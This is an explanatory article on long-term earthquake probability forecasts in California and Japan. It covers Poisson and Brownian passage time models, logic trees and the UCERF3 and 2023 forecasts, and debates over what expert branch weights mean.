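# Logic trees and expert weights in long-term earthquake forecasts for California and Japan

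## Earthquake probabilities and why forecasters average several models

A long-term earthquake forecast gives the probability that an earthquake above a certain size will strike a fault or region within a stated period, usually 30 years. It is less specific than an earthquake prediction, which would name the time and place of a particular earthquake and which nobody has yet made reliably. In California, forecasts are used in building codes, insurance products and emergency plans, according to the USGS public fact sheet *UCERF3* (2015).

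California's official forecasts come from the Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities, which brings together the US Geological Survey (USGS), the state geological survey and the Southern California Earthquake Center, a research consortium. Successive working groups have published forecasts since 1988. The third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, UCERF3, was published in 2015. An earthquake rupture forecast is a model that gives the rate or probability of every possible damaging earthquake in a region over a stated period.

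Japan's counterpart is the Earthquake Research Committee. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the government set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which planned a survey of 98 major active faults, as Shimazaki recounts in *Recent Progress in Long-term Earthquake Forecasts in Japan*. The Committee works under the Headquarters and uses the survey results and historical records to estimate the probabilities it publishes.

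Both bodies have records of only a handful of large earthquakes on most faults, because these earthquakes come many decades or centuries apart. Several models fit so few events about equally well but give different probabilities for the next 30 years.

### Faults and recurrence intervals

A fault is a fracture in the Earth's crust where the rock on one side moves past the rock on the other. Its slip rate is the long-term average speed of that movement, typically between a fraction of a millimetre and a few centimetres a year. Most faults do not move day to day because friction locks them. The plates keep pushing and bend the surrounding rock until the fault gives way and the rock springs back. The American geophysicist Harry Fielding Reid proposed this theory, called elastic rebound, after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. Magnitude (M) measures the size of the resulting earthquake, and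 an increase of one unit means roughly 32 times the energy. Californian forecasts often count earthquakes of M 6.7 and above, the size of the Northridge earthquake that hit Los Angeles in 1994.

If elastic rebound is right, a fault needs time to build up strain again after a large earthquake. If a fault slips three metres in a typical large earthquake and has a slip rate of 20 millimetres a year, the plates need 150 years to restore the strain that one earthquake released. This is the mean recurrence interval, the average time between large earthquakes on the fault. Geologists can also estimate it by digging trenches across a fault and dating the layers that old earthquakes disturbed. Parsons (2008), in *Monte Carlo method for determining earthquake recurrence parameters from short paleoseismic catalogs*, gives a mean of 151 years for the southern Hayward fault, near San Francisco.

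The theory of elastic rebound is less firmly established than its place in the textbooks suggests. In *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, Field, Biasi and colleagues acknowledge that limited data have so far prevented definitive confirmation of elastic rebound for large, damaging earthquakes. They present their model as a best estimate of its effect, assuming that it exists and can be separated from other processes, such as earthquakes triggering other earthquakes.

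### Two ways to get a probability

The simplest model ignores reloading altogether. In the Poisson model the chance of an earthquake does not depend on the time since the last one, and the probability of at least one earthquake in a window of T years is

P = 1 − exp(−T/μ)

where μ is the mean recurrence interval in years and exp is the exponential function. The date of the last earthquake appears nowhere. A fault that broke yesterday and a fault that broke two centuries ago get the same probability if their mean intervals match.

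A renewal model brings the date in: the chance of an earthquake depends on the time since the last one, and each new earthquake resets the clock. The renewal model most used in both countries is the Brownian passage time (BPT) model. Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg (2002), in *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes*, set out its physical basis. Picture the load on a fault climbing steadily from a ground level towards a breaking point, while small random disturbances (the "Brownian" part) jog it up and down. When the load first touches the breaking point, the fault ruptures and the load drops back to the ground level. The time this takes varies from cycle to cycle, with probability density

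f(t) = √(μ / (2πα²t³)) × exp(−(t − μ)² / (2μα²t))

Here t is the time in years since the last earthquake, μ is again the mean interval, and α is the aperiodicity, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. A fault with an α of zero would rupture at equal intervals.

What a forecaster wants is the chance of an earthquake in the next T years on a fault that has already been quiet for t years. Write F(t) for the probability that an interval lasts t years or less, which is the area under f from zero to t. Then

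P = [F(t + T) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

The top line is the probability that the interval ends inside the window. The bottom line is the probability that it lasts beyond t in the first place, and dividing by it throws out all the shorter intervals that the fault has already outlived. F has a closed form, which the Committee printed in its basic methods report, the Headquarters' *長期的な地震発生確率の評価手法について* (2001), whose title means "On methods for evaluating long-term earthquake probabilities":

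F(t) = Φ(u₁) + exp(2/α²) × Φ(−u₂)

with u₁ = (√(t/μ) − √(μ/t))/α and u₂ = (√(t/μ) + √(μ/t))/α. Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so a spreadsheet is enough to do the sum.

Aperiodicity is a difficult input to set. In *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities*, Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues (1999) examined 37 series of repeating earthquakes, ranging from M −0.7 to M 9.2, and proposed 0.5 as a provisional general value. Individual series vary widely around it. In their data, the value is 0.27 for the large earthquakes off Miyagi, in northeastern Japan, and 0.97 for Pallett Creek, a trench site on the San Andreas fault. The Committee estimated 0.24 from four inland faults in Japan. To illustrate a spread of about that size, the Headquarters used a fault with a mean interval of 1,000 years. Some 60 to 70 percent of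 its intervals would fall between roughly 800 and 1,300 years, and about 90 percent between 700 and 1,500.

### One fault, two answers

Suppose large earthquakes on a fault are 150 years apart on average, the last one was 100 years ago, and the aperiodicity is 0.5. What is the chance of another in the next 30 years?

The Poisson answer is 1 − exp(−30/150) = 1 − 0.819, or 0.18.

For BPT, the closed form gives F(100) = 0.274 and F(130) = 0.478, so the conditional probability is (0.478 − 0.274) / (1 − 0.274) = 0.204 / 0.726, or 0.28. This is about one and a half times the probability from the first model for the same fault and mean interval, because the BPT calculation includes the 100 years without an earthquake.

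The size and even the direction of the gap depend on where the fault is in its cycle. The table shows the same calculation for other elapsed times and two other values of α.

| Years since last earthquake | Poisson | BPT, α = 0.3 | BPT, α = 0.5 | BPT, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | below 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 150 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

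BPT gives a much lower probability than Poisson soon after an earthquake and a higher one later. The choice of α matters a great deal at 150 years but hardly at all at 100 years, where the choice of model accounts for nearly all of the difference between 0.18 and 0.28. If a fault stays quiet long enough, its yearly BPT probability levels off at 1/(2μα²), which for α = 0.5 is twice the Poisson rate and gives a 30-year probability of 0.33.

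Japanese newspapers report the rising part of this curve every winter, when the Committee recalculates its probabilities as of January 1. In 2026 the probability of an earthquake of M 7.8 to 8.5 off Nemuro, in Hokkaido, rose from around 80 percent to around 90 percent, Jiji Press reported in *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026). That probability will keep rising until the earthquake happens.

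### Why not pick the better model?

Earthquake records tend to fit the Poisson model less well than the alternatives. In its 2001 report, the Committee fitted six models to the earthquake histories of six Japanese sources, two offshore and four inland. It scored them with the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. Poisson came last on all six sources. For the offshore Nankai earthquakes, for example, it scored 99.0 against 90.1 for BPT. Records from elsewhere support Poisson slightly more. *Statistical Analysis of Paleoseismically Determined Earthquake Recurrence* (2020), a conference poster, reports that a minority of trench records fit a Poisson process well, though most show the hazard growing with time.

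But the same Japanese comparison could not separate the five renewal models from one another in most cases, which is unsurprising with only four to eight intervals per source. The Committee chose BPT largely because it has a physical interpretation, its parameters stay stable when the data include a wrong date, and it gives sensible probabilities for faults that are long overdue. The lognormal model, which earlier Californian groups had used, is almost identical to BPT for most of the cycle. However, it handles long-overdue faults poorly, because its probability of an earthquake starts to fall noticeably once about twice the mean interval has passed.

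The case for the Poisson model is also stronger in practice than its scores suggest. USGS's *Calculating Earthquake Probabilities for the SFBR*, a chapter of the working group's forecast for the San Francisco Bay region for 2002 to 2031, states plainly that the model fails to include the most basic physics of earthquakes. The group kept it anyway, for faults where the time-dependent models might be too poorly constrained or might lack something important, such as the effect of one fault's earthquake on its neighbours. BPT needs the date of the last rupture, and it is not clearly better than Poisson when that date is very uncertain. In the Bay region, the group had firm dates only for the San Andreas segments and the southern Hayward fault. Elsewhere, the range of possible dates was 63 years wide on the best-constrained segment and 666 years wide on the worst.

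Japan also uses both models, and mostly chooses between them by rule. The Headquarters' *長期的な地震発生確率の評価手法について（追補）* (2025), a supplement to the 2001 report, restates the rule. The Committee uses BPT where it knows the earthquake history including the latest event, a variant called the time-predictable model where it also knows how far the fault slipped, and Poisson where it does not know when the latest event happened. In the Bay region, the working group instead ran Poisson, BPT and three other models and gave each a weight in the result.

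### Two kinds of not knowing

The worked example contains two sorts of uncertainty, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart.

If the BPT model were proven correct for this fault, with μ exactly 150 and α exactly 0.5, the probability of an earthquake in the next 30 years would be settled at 0.28. But nobody would know whether the earthquake would happen in that time. Seismologists call the randomness that remains within a given model aleatory variability.

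The disagreement between 0.18 and 0.28, by contrast, reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model or value is right. A longer record or better physics could in principle show which model describes the fault.

The division between randomness and lack of knowledge depends on the model. In a Poisson model, the standard deviation of the intervals between earthquakes equals their mean, so the fault has in effect an aperiodicity of 1, and much of what the Brownian passage time (BPT) model treats as regular reloading becomes chance. Aperiodicity (α) involves both kinds of uncertainty, since α measures how random a fault's earthquake timing is, but not knowing whether α is 0.3 or 0.7 is a lack of knowledge.

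Epistemic uncertainty can be large. According to USGS, nobody in the working group believed that the chance of at least one earthquake of M 6.7 or more somewhere in the Bay region over 30 years was outside the range of about 0.4 to 0.9, and few members would have ruled out any value within it.

### A logic tree with one choice

Forecasters track this kind of uncertainty with a logic tree, a diagram of modelling choices in which each path from root to tip is one complete model. The smallest useful tree has a single choice. For the example fault, the root splits into a Poisson branch, which ends in a forecast of 0.18, and a BPT branch, which ends in a forecast of 0.28. Each branch also has a branch weight between 0 and 1, and the weights at each choice sum to 1.

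In a hypothetical example, a panel gives the Poisson model a weight of 0.4 and the BPT model a weight of 0.6. The weighted average of their probabilities is 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.24, which the panel would publish if it had to publish a single number. The weights reflect how believable the panel finds each model, so the average would change if the panel changed its mind, even without a new earthquake or new trench data. The logic tree also keeps the two separate probabilities, so readers can see how far apart they are.

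The Bay region group also used three values for the aperiodicity α. It gave half the weight to the middle value, 0.5, and divided the rest between a low value of 0.3 (weight 0.2) and a high value of 0.7 (weight 0.3). Adding these values to the BPT branch gives the example four complete models. Each model's weight is the product of the weights along its path, so BPT with α = 0.3 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The average stays at 0.24 because α makes little difference at this point in the fault's cycle. It would shift for a fault 150 years into the same cycle. The Committee's 2001 method also includes logic trees, for faults that might rupture in several different patterns, and leaves the weights to be worked out separately for each case. In UCERF3, the choices extend to the shape of the faults and how fast they slip, and Field and colleagues produce 5,760 different forecasts.

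## Laying out the branches of the California forecast

The 5,760 forecasts in UCERF3 come from a logic tree with eight choices, arranged in the order a forecaster has to make them. The fault model maps the faults, and the deformation model gives each of them a slip rate. The earthquake rate model converts the slip into a long-term rate for every possible earthquake. The probability model converts those rates into probabilities for a stated period, such as the 30 years after 2014.

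Field, Arrowsmith and colleagues set out the first seven choices in *Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, Version 3 (UCERF3)*. These choices do not depend on when each fault last broke. The table lists all eight choices and shows how quickly the number of branches grows.

| Choice | Alternatives | Number | Branches so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault model | Two maps of the fault system | 2 | 2 |
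| Deformation model | Geologic, NeoKinema, Zeng, averaged block model | 4 | 8 |
| Scaling relation | Five ways to get magnitude and slip from a rupture's dimensions | 5 | 40 |
| Slip pattern | Tapered or uniform along the rupture | 2 | 80 |
| Total rate of M 5 and above | 6.5, 7.9 or 9.6 a year | 3 | 240 |
| Largest earthquake off the mapped faults | M 7.3, 7.6 or 7.9 | 3 | 720 |
| Map of earthquakes off the mapped faults | Broad or fine smoothing | 2 | 1,440 |
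| Probability model | Poisson, or BPT with three levels of aperiodicity | 4 | 5,760 |

### Faults and slip rates

A fault model is a list of about 350 fault sections, each described by a line on the map, a depth range and a dip (the angle at which the fault slopes into the ground). For several groups of faults, the evidence allows more than one shape. If those shapes could combine freely, ten faults with two versions each would need 1,024 fault models, and every extra fault model adds 720 branches to the tree. The working group instead bundled the alternatives into two fault models. As a result, one version of a fault always comes with a particular version of another, even where nothing links the two.

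The deformation models exist because direct measurements of slip rate are scarce. Geologists get a slip rate by dating a feature that the fault has cut and measuring how far apart the pieces have moved. If a stream bed is 10,000 years old and its two halves are now 200 metres apart, the fault has slipped at an average of 20 millimetres a year. Only about 150 of the 350 fault sections have data like this. GPS fills some of the gaps, but each station records the combined effect of all the faults around it, so scientists need a model to divide the movement among them.

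In UCERF2, the previous statewide forecast, experts used their judgement to resolve conflicts between geological and GPS data. UCERF3 has four separate models. The Geologic model uses no GPS data. For little-studied faults, it relies on older slip-rate estimates or on how recently the fault moved. For example, a fault last active within about the past 130,000 years might be assigned a slip rate of 0.2 to 1 millimetre a year. The other three models fit GPS and geological data together. NeoKinema calculates how the crust deforms both on and between faults. The Zeng model represents each fault as a surface that slips steadily below a locked upper part, and keeps slip rates as close as possible to the geological ones. The averaged block model combines five models that treat the crust, to varying degrees, as a set of rigid blocks.

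The two kinds of data conflict most clearly on the southern San Andreas fault. The geological data imply that ground velocity changes sharply across the fault, but the GPS velocities change more gradually, so the models that use GPS assign some of the slip to other faults. At one site in the Mojave Desert, where the average slip in an earthquake is 2.87 metres, the Geologic model implies an earthquake every 94 years, compared with 113 years for NeoKinema, 152 for Zeng and 165 for the averaged block model. The GPS record covers about two decades, and Field and colleagues say they do not know how well it represents the geological record, which covers thousands of years.

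### From slip to earthquakes

To convert a fault's slip rate into an earthquake rate, a forecaster needs to know how far the fault slips in each earthquake, which the scaling relations estimate. All five alternatives calculate a rupture's magnitude from its area. Three then calculate the slip from the magnitude, and two estimate it from the rupture's length, using measurements of slip at the surface.

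This choice reflects a dispute over how deep large ruptures go. Small earthquakes in California stop at a depth of around 12 kilometres. If large ruptures stop there too, they need more slip to reach their magnitude than if they extend deeper. For a rupture 400 kilometres long and 11 kilometres deep, the Hanks and Bakun relation, which works from magnitude, gives an average slip of 6.6 metres, while the constant-stress-drop relation, which works from length, gives 3.9 metres. On a fault with a slip rate of 20 millimetres a year, one such earthquake would release about 330 years of slip in the first case and about 190 in the second. The working group allowed only five pairings because some combinations contradict each other. For example, using Hanks and Bakun for magnitude and constant stress drop for slip would make long ruptures implausibly deep.

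The choice between tapered and uniform slip along a rupture matters less. Averaged over 13 mapped ruptures, slip tapers off towards both ends. But the deformation models do not reduce the slip rate where a fault ends, so the tapered pattern requires extra small earthquakes there to make up the difference. Uniform slip avoids this problem but fits the mapped ruptures less well.

The other three choices in the rate model mostly concern smaller earthquakes and those on unmapped faults. The total rate of earthquakes of M 5 and above is uncertain because the record begins only in 1850 and activity has varied since then. No earthquake of M 8 or more has occurred since 1850, so Field and colleagues think the period was probably quieter than the long-term average.

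UCERF2 capped earthquakes off the mapped faults at M 7.0 in most places. In 2010 the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake in northern Mexico reached M 7.2, and it was unclear whether it belonged to a mapped fault. The lowest maximum in UCERF3 is therefore M 7.3. Even this is hard to reconcile with the deformation models, because it would mean much of the movement between faults happens without earthquakes. There is no direct evidence for the highest value, M 7.9.

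The last choice in the rate model is where those off-fault earthquakes occur. Both candidate maps spread past earthquakes over their surroundings. The older one uses earthquakes of M 4 and above and mostly smooths them over a fixed distance of 50 kilometres. The newer one includes earthquakes down to M 2.5 and smooths less where earthquakes are dense. Finer smoothing has done better in formal forecasting tests and agrees better with surveys of precariously balanced rocks, which strong shaking would have knocked over. The broader map may still suit the larger earthquakes and longer periods that matter for building codes. A third option, based on the deformation models, received no weight because the working group ran out of time.

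### Why UCERF3 relaxed segmentation

The forecaster must decide where ruptures may start and stop before calculating earthquake rates for any of these branches. Earlier California forecasts relied on segmentation, the assumption that ruptures stop at fixed boundaries along or between faults.

Suppose a fault has two halves, each with a slip rate of 20 millimetres a year. A rupture of one half slips 2 metres, and a rupture of both slips 4 metres. If every rupture stops at the boundary between the halves, each half has to break once every 100 years, whereas one larger earthquake every 200 years is enough if they always break together. Segmentation therefore produces more moderate earthquakes and fewer large ones from the same slip.

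For years, Californian forecasts had given more earthquakes between M 6.5 and 7 than the state had experienced, and UCERF2 needed ad hoc adjustments to bring the number down. The UCERF2 group suspected that segmentation was the cause, partly because the 1992 Landers earthquake in California and the 2002 Denali earthquake in Alaska had each broken several faults. Soon after UCERF2 came out, the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake also broke several faults, and the M 9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 broke through zones that Japanese forecasters had treated separately.

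For UCERF3, the working group divided the faults into subsections, typically about 6 kilometres long, with 2,606 on the first fault map. A rupture can be any chain of two or more neighbouring subsections that passes a set of plausibility tests. For example, it may not jump a gap of more than 5 kilometres or normally turn by more than 60 degrees from one subsection to the next. Where two faults meet, a stress calculation must also show that one could plausibly trigger the other. This leaves 253,706 possible ruptures on the first map and 305,709 on the second. Translated to the first map, UCERF2 has 7,773. On the Peninsula section of the San Andreas fault, south of San Francisco, Field and colleagues count six sizes of rupture in the main version of UCERF2 and more than 49,000 in UCERF3.

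As expected, the average forecast rate of earthquakes of M 6.7 and above fell from one every 4.9 years statewide to one every 6.3, while the rate for M 8 and above rose from one every 680 years to one every 500. Other inputs changed at the same time, so segmentation does not account for all of the difference.

The 5-kilometre limit is a weak point. It is based on past ruptures and computer simulations, but it depends on knowing how faults connect at depth, which forecasters mostly do not. Field and colleagues acknowledge that they have certainly included some unlikely ruptures and left out some plausible ones, and that a few faults may behave as isolated segments. The Cucamonga fault, east of Los Angeles, for example, might never rupture with its neighbours, but UCERF3 has no branch for that possibility. Reviewers asked for a version with the UCERF2 boundaries restored, but the building-code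 deadline left no time for it.

### The grand inversion

There are too many possible ruptures to assign each one a rate by hand, so the working group wrote down the totals the rates must add up to and had a computer search for sets of rates that fit. Seismologists call this an inversion, because it works backwards from observations to the quantities that produced them. The group nicknamed theirs the "grand inversion" because it covers every fault in the state at once.

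The central equation balances slip. For each subsection s,

Σ Dₛᵣ fᵣ = vₛ

where fᵣ is the unknown yearly rate of rupture r, Dₛᵣ is how far that rupture slips on subsection s, and vₛ is the slip rate from the deformation model. The sum runs over all ruptures. In words, the slip from all the earthquakes on a subsection has to add up to its long-term slip rate, after a deduction for slow movement that causes no earthquakes and for small earthquakes.

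Several other constraints apply at the same time:

- Ruptures have to pass each of 31 trench sites about as often as the trenches indicate. The equation allows for earthquakes that leave no visible trace, since a trench records roughly 80 percent of M 7 ruptures but only about 10 percent of those of M 6.
- The total number of earthquakes at each magnitude, in northern and in southern California, has to match the regional pattern.
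- The mix of magnitudes on each fault has to stay close to a pattern based on UCERF2.
- Earthquakes of about M 6 at Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault, have to occur every 25 years, as they have historically.
- Rates have to vary smoothly along faults that have trench sites, because an early version simply piled up earthquakes at the trenches.

These constraints give about 37,000 equations for more than 250,000 unknown rates, so many different sets of rates fit equally well. The fault with two halves has the same problem on a small scale. It has two equations, one for each half, but three unknowns: the rates of the two single ruptures and of the joint one. Separate ruptures every 100 years fit, as do joint ruptures every 200 years, or a mixture in which each half breaks alone every 200 years and both break together every 400. If a trench on one half showed an earthquake every 133 years,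 only the mixture would fit. California does not have nearly enough trenches to determine the rates on every fault this way.

The working group searched for solutions with simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metal. The computer starts with a trial set of rates, changes one at random and recalculates the misfit to all the constraints. It keeps any change that improves the fit. It also keeps some changes that make the fit worse, though fewer as the run goes on, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution. Because the changes are random, a second run ends with a different set of rates.

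The group ran the search ten times on each of the 1,440 branches and averaged the results. At about five hours a run, this would have taken a single desktop computer eight years, so they used supercomputers. Each run needs only about 10,000 ruptures to fit the data, 4 percent of those available, and leaves the rest at a very low minimum rate. Some reviewers disliked this. Field and colleagues reply that the problem has no unique solution unless one imposes segmentation, and that the differences between runs hardly affect the forecast of shaking. A building's risk depends on how often any rupture passes nearby, and exactly where the rupture ends makes little difference.

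The constraints can also conflict. On the Carrizo section of the San Andreas fault, evidence from trenches suggests an earthquake every 115 years, but the average UCERF3 model gives one every 193. Adding earthquakes there would require removing them elsewhere to keep the regional total, which would worsen the fit to slip rates on other faults.

The working group gave zero weight to branches that assumed individual faults follow the Gutenberg–Richter distribution, in which each step up of one magnitude unit makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. Earthquakes follow this distribution across large regions, and some seismologists think they do on individual faults too. But under this assumption, the faults in the model produced far more earthquakes than the regional total allowed. Matching that total would have meant removing between 25 and 63 percent of the slip from the faults, or making another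 equally drastic change. Field and colleagues call this possibly one of their most important findings. It shows that the assumption is incompatible with the rest of their model, but the rest of the model could be wrong instead.

### Adding the time since the last earthquake

The fourth part of the tree applies four probability models to each of the 1,440 sets of long-term rates. One is the Poisson model, and the other three use BPT with low, middle or high aperiodicity. The tree includes all four because, as the last section explained, the data cannot settle how regular earthquakes are.

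Relaxing segmentation made renewal models harder to apply. A renewal model needs a mean interval and a date for the last earthquake, and both are easy to define for a segment that always breaks as a unit. A rupture in UCERF3 may cover dozens of subsections that last broke at different times. It also overlaps thousands of other ruptures, so its own rate is very low. In simulations, the UCERF2 method already produced earthquakes more often than its input rates specified, and relaxing segmentation made this mismatch worse.

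Field and colleagues solve this by taking two area-weighted averages over the subsections in each rupture, one of the mean intervals and one of the time since the last earthquake as a fraction of each interval. Suppose a rupture covers two equal subsections with mean intervals of 150 and 250 years, and both last broke 150 years ago. The average interval is 200 years. The fractions are 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8, so the rupture is treated as 160 years into a 200-year cycle. With an aperiodicity of 0.5, BPT gives a 30-year probability of 0.24, against 0.14 for Poisson. Their ratio, about 1.7, is the probability gain, which is used to scale up the rupture's own small long-term rate.

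One alternative from UCERF2, the "empirical model", was removed at this stage. It lowered earthquake rates across the state because recent decades had been quieter than the period since 1850 as a whole. A new analysis found a significant decrease in only three fairly small areas, and nobody had a physical explanation for it. Almost no one in the working group wanted to keep the model.

### The 2023 tree for the western United States

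The next official model covers the whole country outside Alaska and Hawaii. In *The USGS 2023 Conterminous U.S. Time-Independent Earthquake Rupture Forecast*, Field, Milner and colleagues apply a single tree to nearly all faults in the western states, including California's. The model is time-independent, with no equivalent of UCERF3's four probability models, and its developers left elastic rebound and earthquake clustering for later work.

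| Choice | UCERF3, long-term part | Western US, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault model | 2 | 1 |
| Deformation model | 4 | 5 |
| Scaling relation | 5 | 6 |
| Slip pattern | 2 | 1 |
| How closely to fit the trench data | 1 | 3 |
| Segmentation | 1 | 5 |
| Mix of large and small earthquakes on faults | 1 | 5 |
| Total rate of M 5 and above | 3 | 3 |
| Largest earthquake off the mapped faults | 3 | 3 |
| Smoothing of past earthquakes | 2 | 2 |
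| Method of removing aftershocks before smoothing | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 1,440 | 121,500 |

The newer forecast drops UCERF3's second fault map and tapered slip pattern, because studies of shaking and of financial losses had repeatedly found that they made too little difference to justify the extra computation. Each two-way choice doubles the number of inversions, so keeping both would have raised it from 2,250 to 9,000. However, the choice of fault map did have some influence in UCERF3 in particular places, as one would expect where the maps differ. Field and colleagues warn that any branch might be the most important one at some location or for some purpose.

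The segmentation branches of the 2023 tree cover both sides of a dispute over UCERF3. The geologist David Schwartz argued in 2018 that it joined faults together too readily, and the seismologist Morgan Page countered in 2021 that it did not do so readily enough. The branch that allows the most joining lets ruptures jump gaps of up to 15 kilometres without penalty. The most restrictive branch, called "Classic", keeps ruptures on their own fault, apart from a list of special cases such as the San Andreas.

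On the three branches in between, jumps become less common as the gap widens. The middle branch applies no penalty up to 2 kilometres. Beyond that, the share of the less active fault's ruptures that may cross a gap of d kilometres is at most exp(−(d − 2)/3). For a 5-kilometre gap, this limit is 37 percent, compared with 61 percent on the low-segmentation branch and 14 percent on the high-segmentation branch. UCERF3 applied no penalty up to 5 kilometres and allowed no jumps beyond that.

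The branches for the mix of large and small earthquakes use five b-values from 0 to 1. The b-value measures how fast earthquakes become rarer with magnitude. With a b-value of 1, each magnitude unit makes them ten times rarer, and with a b-value of 0 they are equally common at every magnitude up to the maximum. Since the slip rate is fixed, a higher b-value means more earthquakes, most of them smaller. The highest value is close to the hypothesis that UCERF3 rejected, though it now applies only to ruptures at least as long as the fault is deep. On some branches with high b-values or strong segmentation, the faults still produce too many moderate earthquakes to fit the regional total.

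These branches also correct an assumption in UCERF3, which suggested that repeated annealing runs could represent the uncertainty that comes from having many solutions. Later work showed that the runs cover the range of solutions unevenly, because the result depends on the starting point and on how the computer picks ruptures to change. Choosing a b-value first lets the forecaster control which part of the range each inversion samples.

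The full tree has 121,500 branches but needs only 2,250 inversions, because the 2023 method solves for the faults first and then fits the 54 combinations of choices about off-fault earthquakes around each result. In UCERF3, the target for the faults depended on the off-fault choices, so each of those choices required new inversions. The code is also faster, so each inversion takes about an hour on a desktop computer.

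### Do uncertain values vary together?

Both trees simplify by applying each branch's b-value to every fault in the western United States. There is no obvious reason why a fault in Utah should have the same b-value as one near San Diego, although adjacent sections of a fault probably resemble each other, since they take part in the same large earthquakes.

The number of branches grows quickly with the number of faults that vary independently. The 2018 national model had three possible dips for many faults outside California: 35, 50 and 65 degrees. If the dips of all the faults vary together, this choice adds three branches. If 100 faults vary independently, it adds 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Field and colleagues put the number at 1 million, which is 100³, but the correct figure strengthens their point that no computer could work through all the branches.

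The correlation between dips on different faults is harder to handle than the number of branches. A forecaster could draw a random dip for each fault, repeat this a few thousand times and get a good picture of the spread without visiting every branch. But dips are probably similar on neighbouring faults and unrelated on distant ones. To draw realistic samples, the forecaster would need to know how the similarity decreases with distance, and Field and colleagues say that working this out is not yet feasible.

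Drawing each fault's slip rate independently could contradict the data. If two parallel faults lie between a pair of GPS stations, the station data constrain the total movement across both faults but not how it is divided, so a high slip rate on one requires a low rate on the other. Independent draws would often make both rates high or both low, giving the wrong total. A complete deformation model keeps the total right, but it represents only one of many possible ways to divide it.

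How much the simplification matters depends on the use. The risk at a single building comes mostly from a few nearby faults, and the errors on those may well go the same way. For an insurer with policies across a whole state, errors on distant faults should partly cancel out. Suppose 100 faults contribute equally to the insurer's expected losses, and each contribution is uncertain by 20 percent. If the errors all go the same way, the total is uncertain by 20 percent. If they are independent, the uncertainty falls by a factor of √100, to 2 percent. A tree that moves all the faults together can therefore make statewide losses look much more uncertain than they are. Field and colleagues suggest that studies of statewide losses might reduce the weights of the most extreme branches, but they do not say by how much.

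## What a branch weight means and how to obtain one from experts

A logic tree cannot give an average until every branch has a weight. In the earlier example, a panel gave the Poisson model a weight of 0.4 and BPT a weight of 0.6 for a fault that last broke 100 years ago. The 0.28 at the end of the BPT branch is the chance of an earthquake in the next 30 years if BPT describes the fault correctly. Seismologists disagree about what kind of number the 0.6 is.

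Most of the argument over what the weights mean comes from probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which estimates the probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level. PSHA combines an earthquake rupture forecast with models of how shaking weakens with distance, and those models need weights too. According to *Logic trees*, part of the manual for the OpenQuake hazard program, scientists have debated the meaning of the weights intensely since 2005.

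### Four readings of a weight

| Reading | What a weight of 0.6 on BPT means | What the branches must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | BPT has a 60 percent probability of being the correct model | Exactly one is correct |
| Best available | BPT has a 60 percent probability of being better than the other models on the tree | Exactly one is best |
| Bet | The expert would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if BPT is the model to use | Exactly one ticket pays out |
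| Rating | BPT deserves one and a half times as much influence as Poisson | They are a fair sample of reasonable models |

The choice of reading matters because under the first three the weighted average follows from a theorem, the law of total probability:

P(E) = Σ P(E | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ)

Here E is the earthquake, Hᵢ is the hypothesis that branch i is right, P(E | Hᵢ) is the forecast at the end of that branch, and P(Hᵢ) is the branch's weight. The theorem holds only if the hypotheses are mutually exclusive (no two can both be right) and collectively exhaustive (one of them must be right).

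Suppose the panel believes that Poisson has a probability of 0.3, BPT 0.5, and some model nobody has thought of 0.2. The two known branches contribute 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.19. The total could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.39, depending on what the unknown model would forecast. A forecaster who leaves that model out and rescales the other two weights to 0.375 and 0.625, so that they add up to 1, gets 0.24. This in effect assumes that the unknown model would also give 0.24.

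If we treat branch weights as ratings, there is no theorem for them to violate. The weighted average is then a reasonable summary of several models, but calling it the probability of an earthquake needs further argument.

### Must one branch be right?

Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubted that the branches of real logic trees are both exclusive and exhaustive, as analysts treat them when combining them. If they are not, the result may not be the probability it appears to be, even if the arithmetic is correct.

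In UCERF3, different values of one parameter are mutually exclusive, since a fault's aperiodicity cannot be both 0.3 and 0.5. They are not exhaustive, since it could be 0.4, but the forecaster can fix this by letting each value represent a range. Whole models are harder to make mutually exclusive. The Zeng deformation model's slip rates are as close as possible to the geological ones, so it partly overlaps with the Geologic model, and both could be nearly right on some faults.

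The bigger problem is that a logic tree's branches may not cover every possibility. UCERF3 has no branch on which the Cucamonga fault always breaks alone, although its developers think it might. Before 2011, Japanese forecasters treated the zones off Tohoku separately, and no set of weights on models with those boundaries could have forecast the M 9 earthquake that ruptured across them.

Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, distinguish a strong and a weak sense of "exhaustive". In the strong sense, a tree includes every possible value, which is feasible for a parameter such as magnitude. In the weak sense, it includes every model that scientists take seriously. The weak sense is achievable, but the theorem requires the strong one, and a tree that is exhaustive only in the weak sense may omit the right model because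 it may not be in the literature yet. The two conditions also conflict, because adding models makes the tree more complete but raises the risk of counting the same idea twice.

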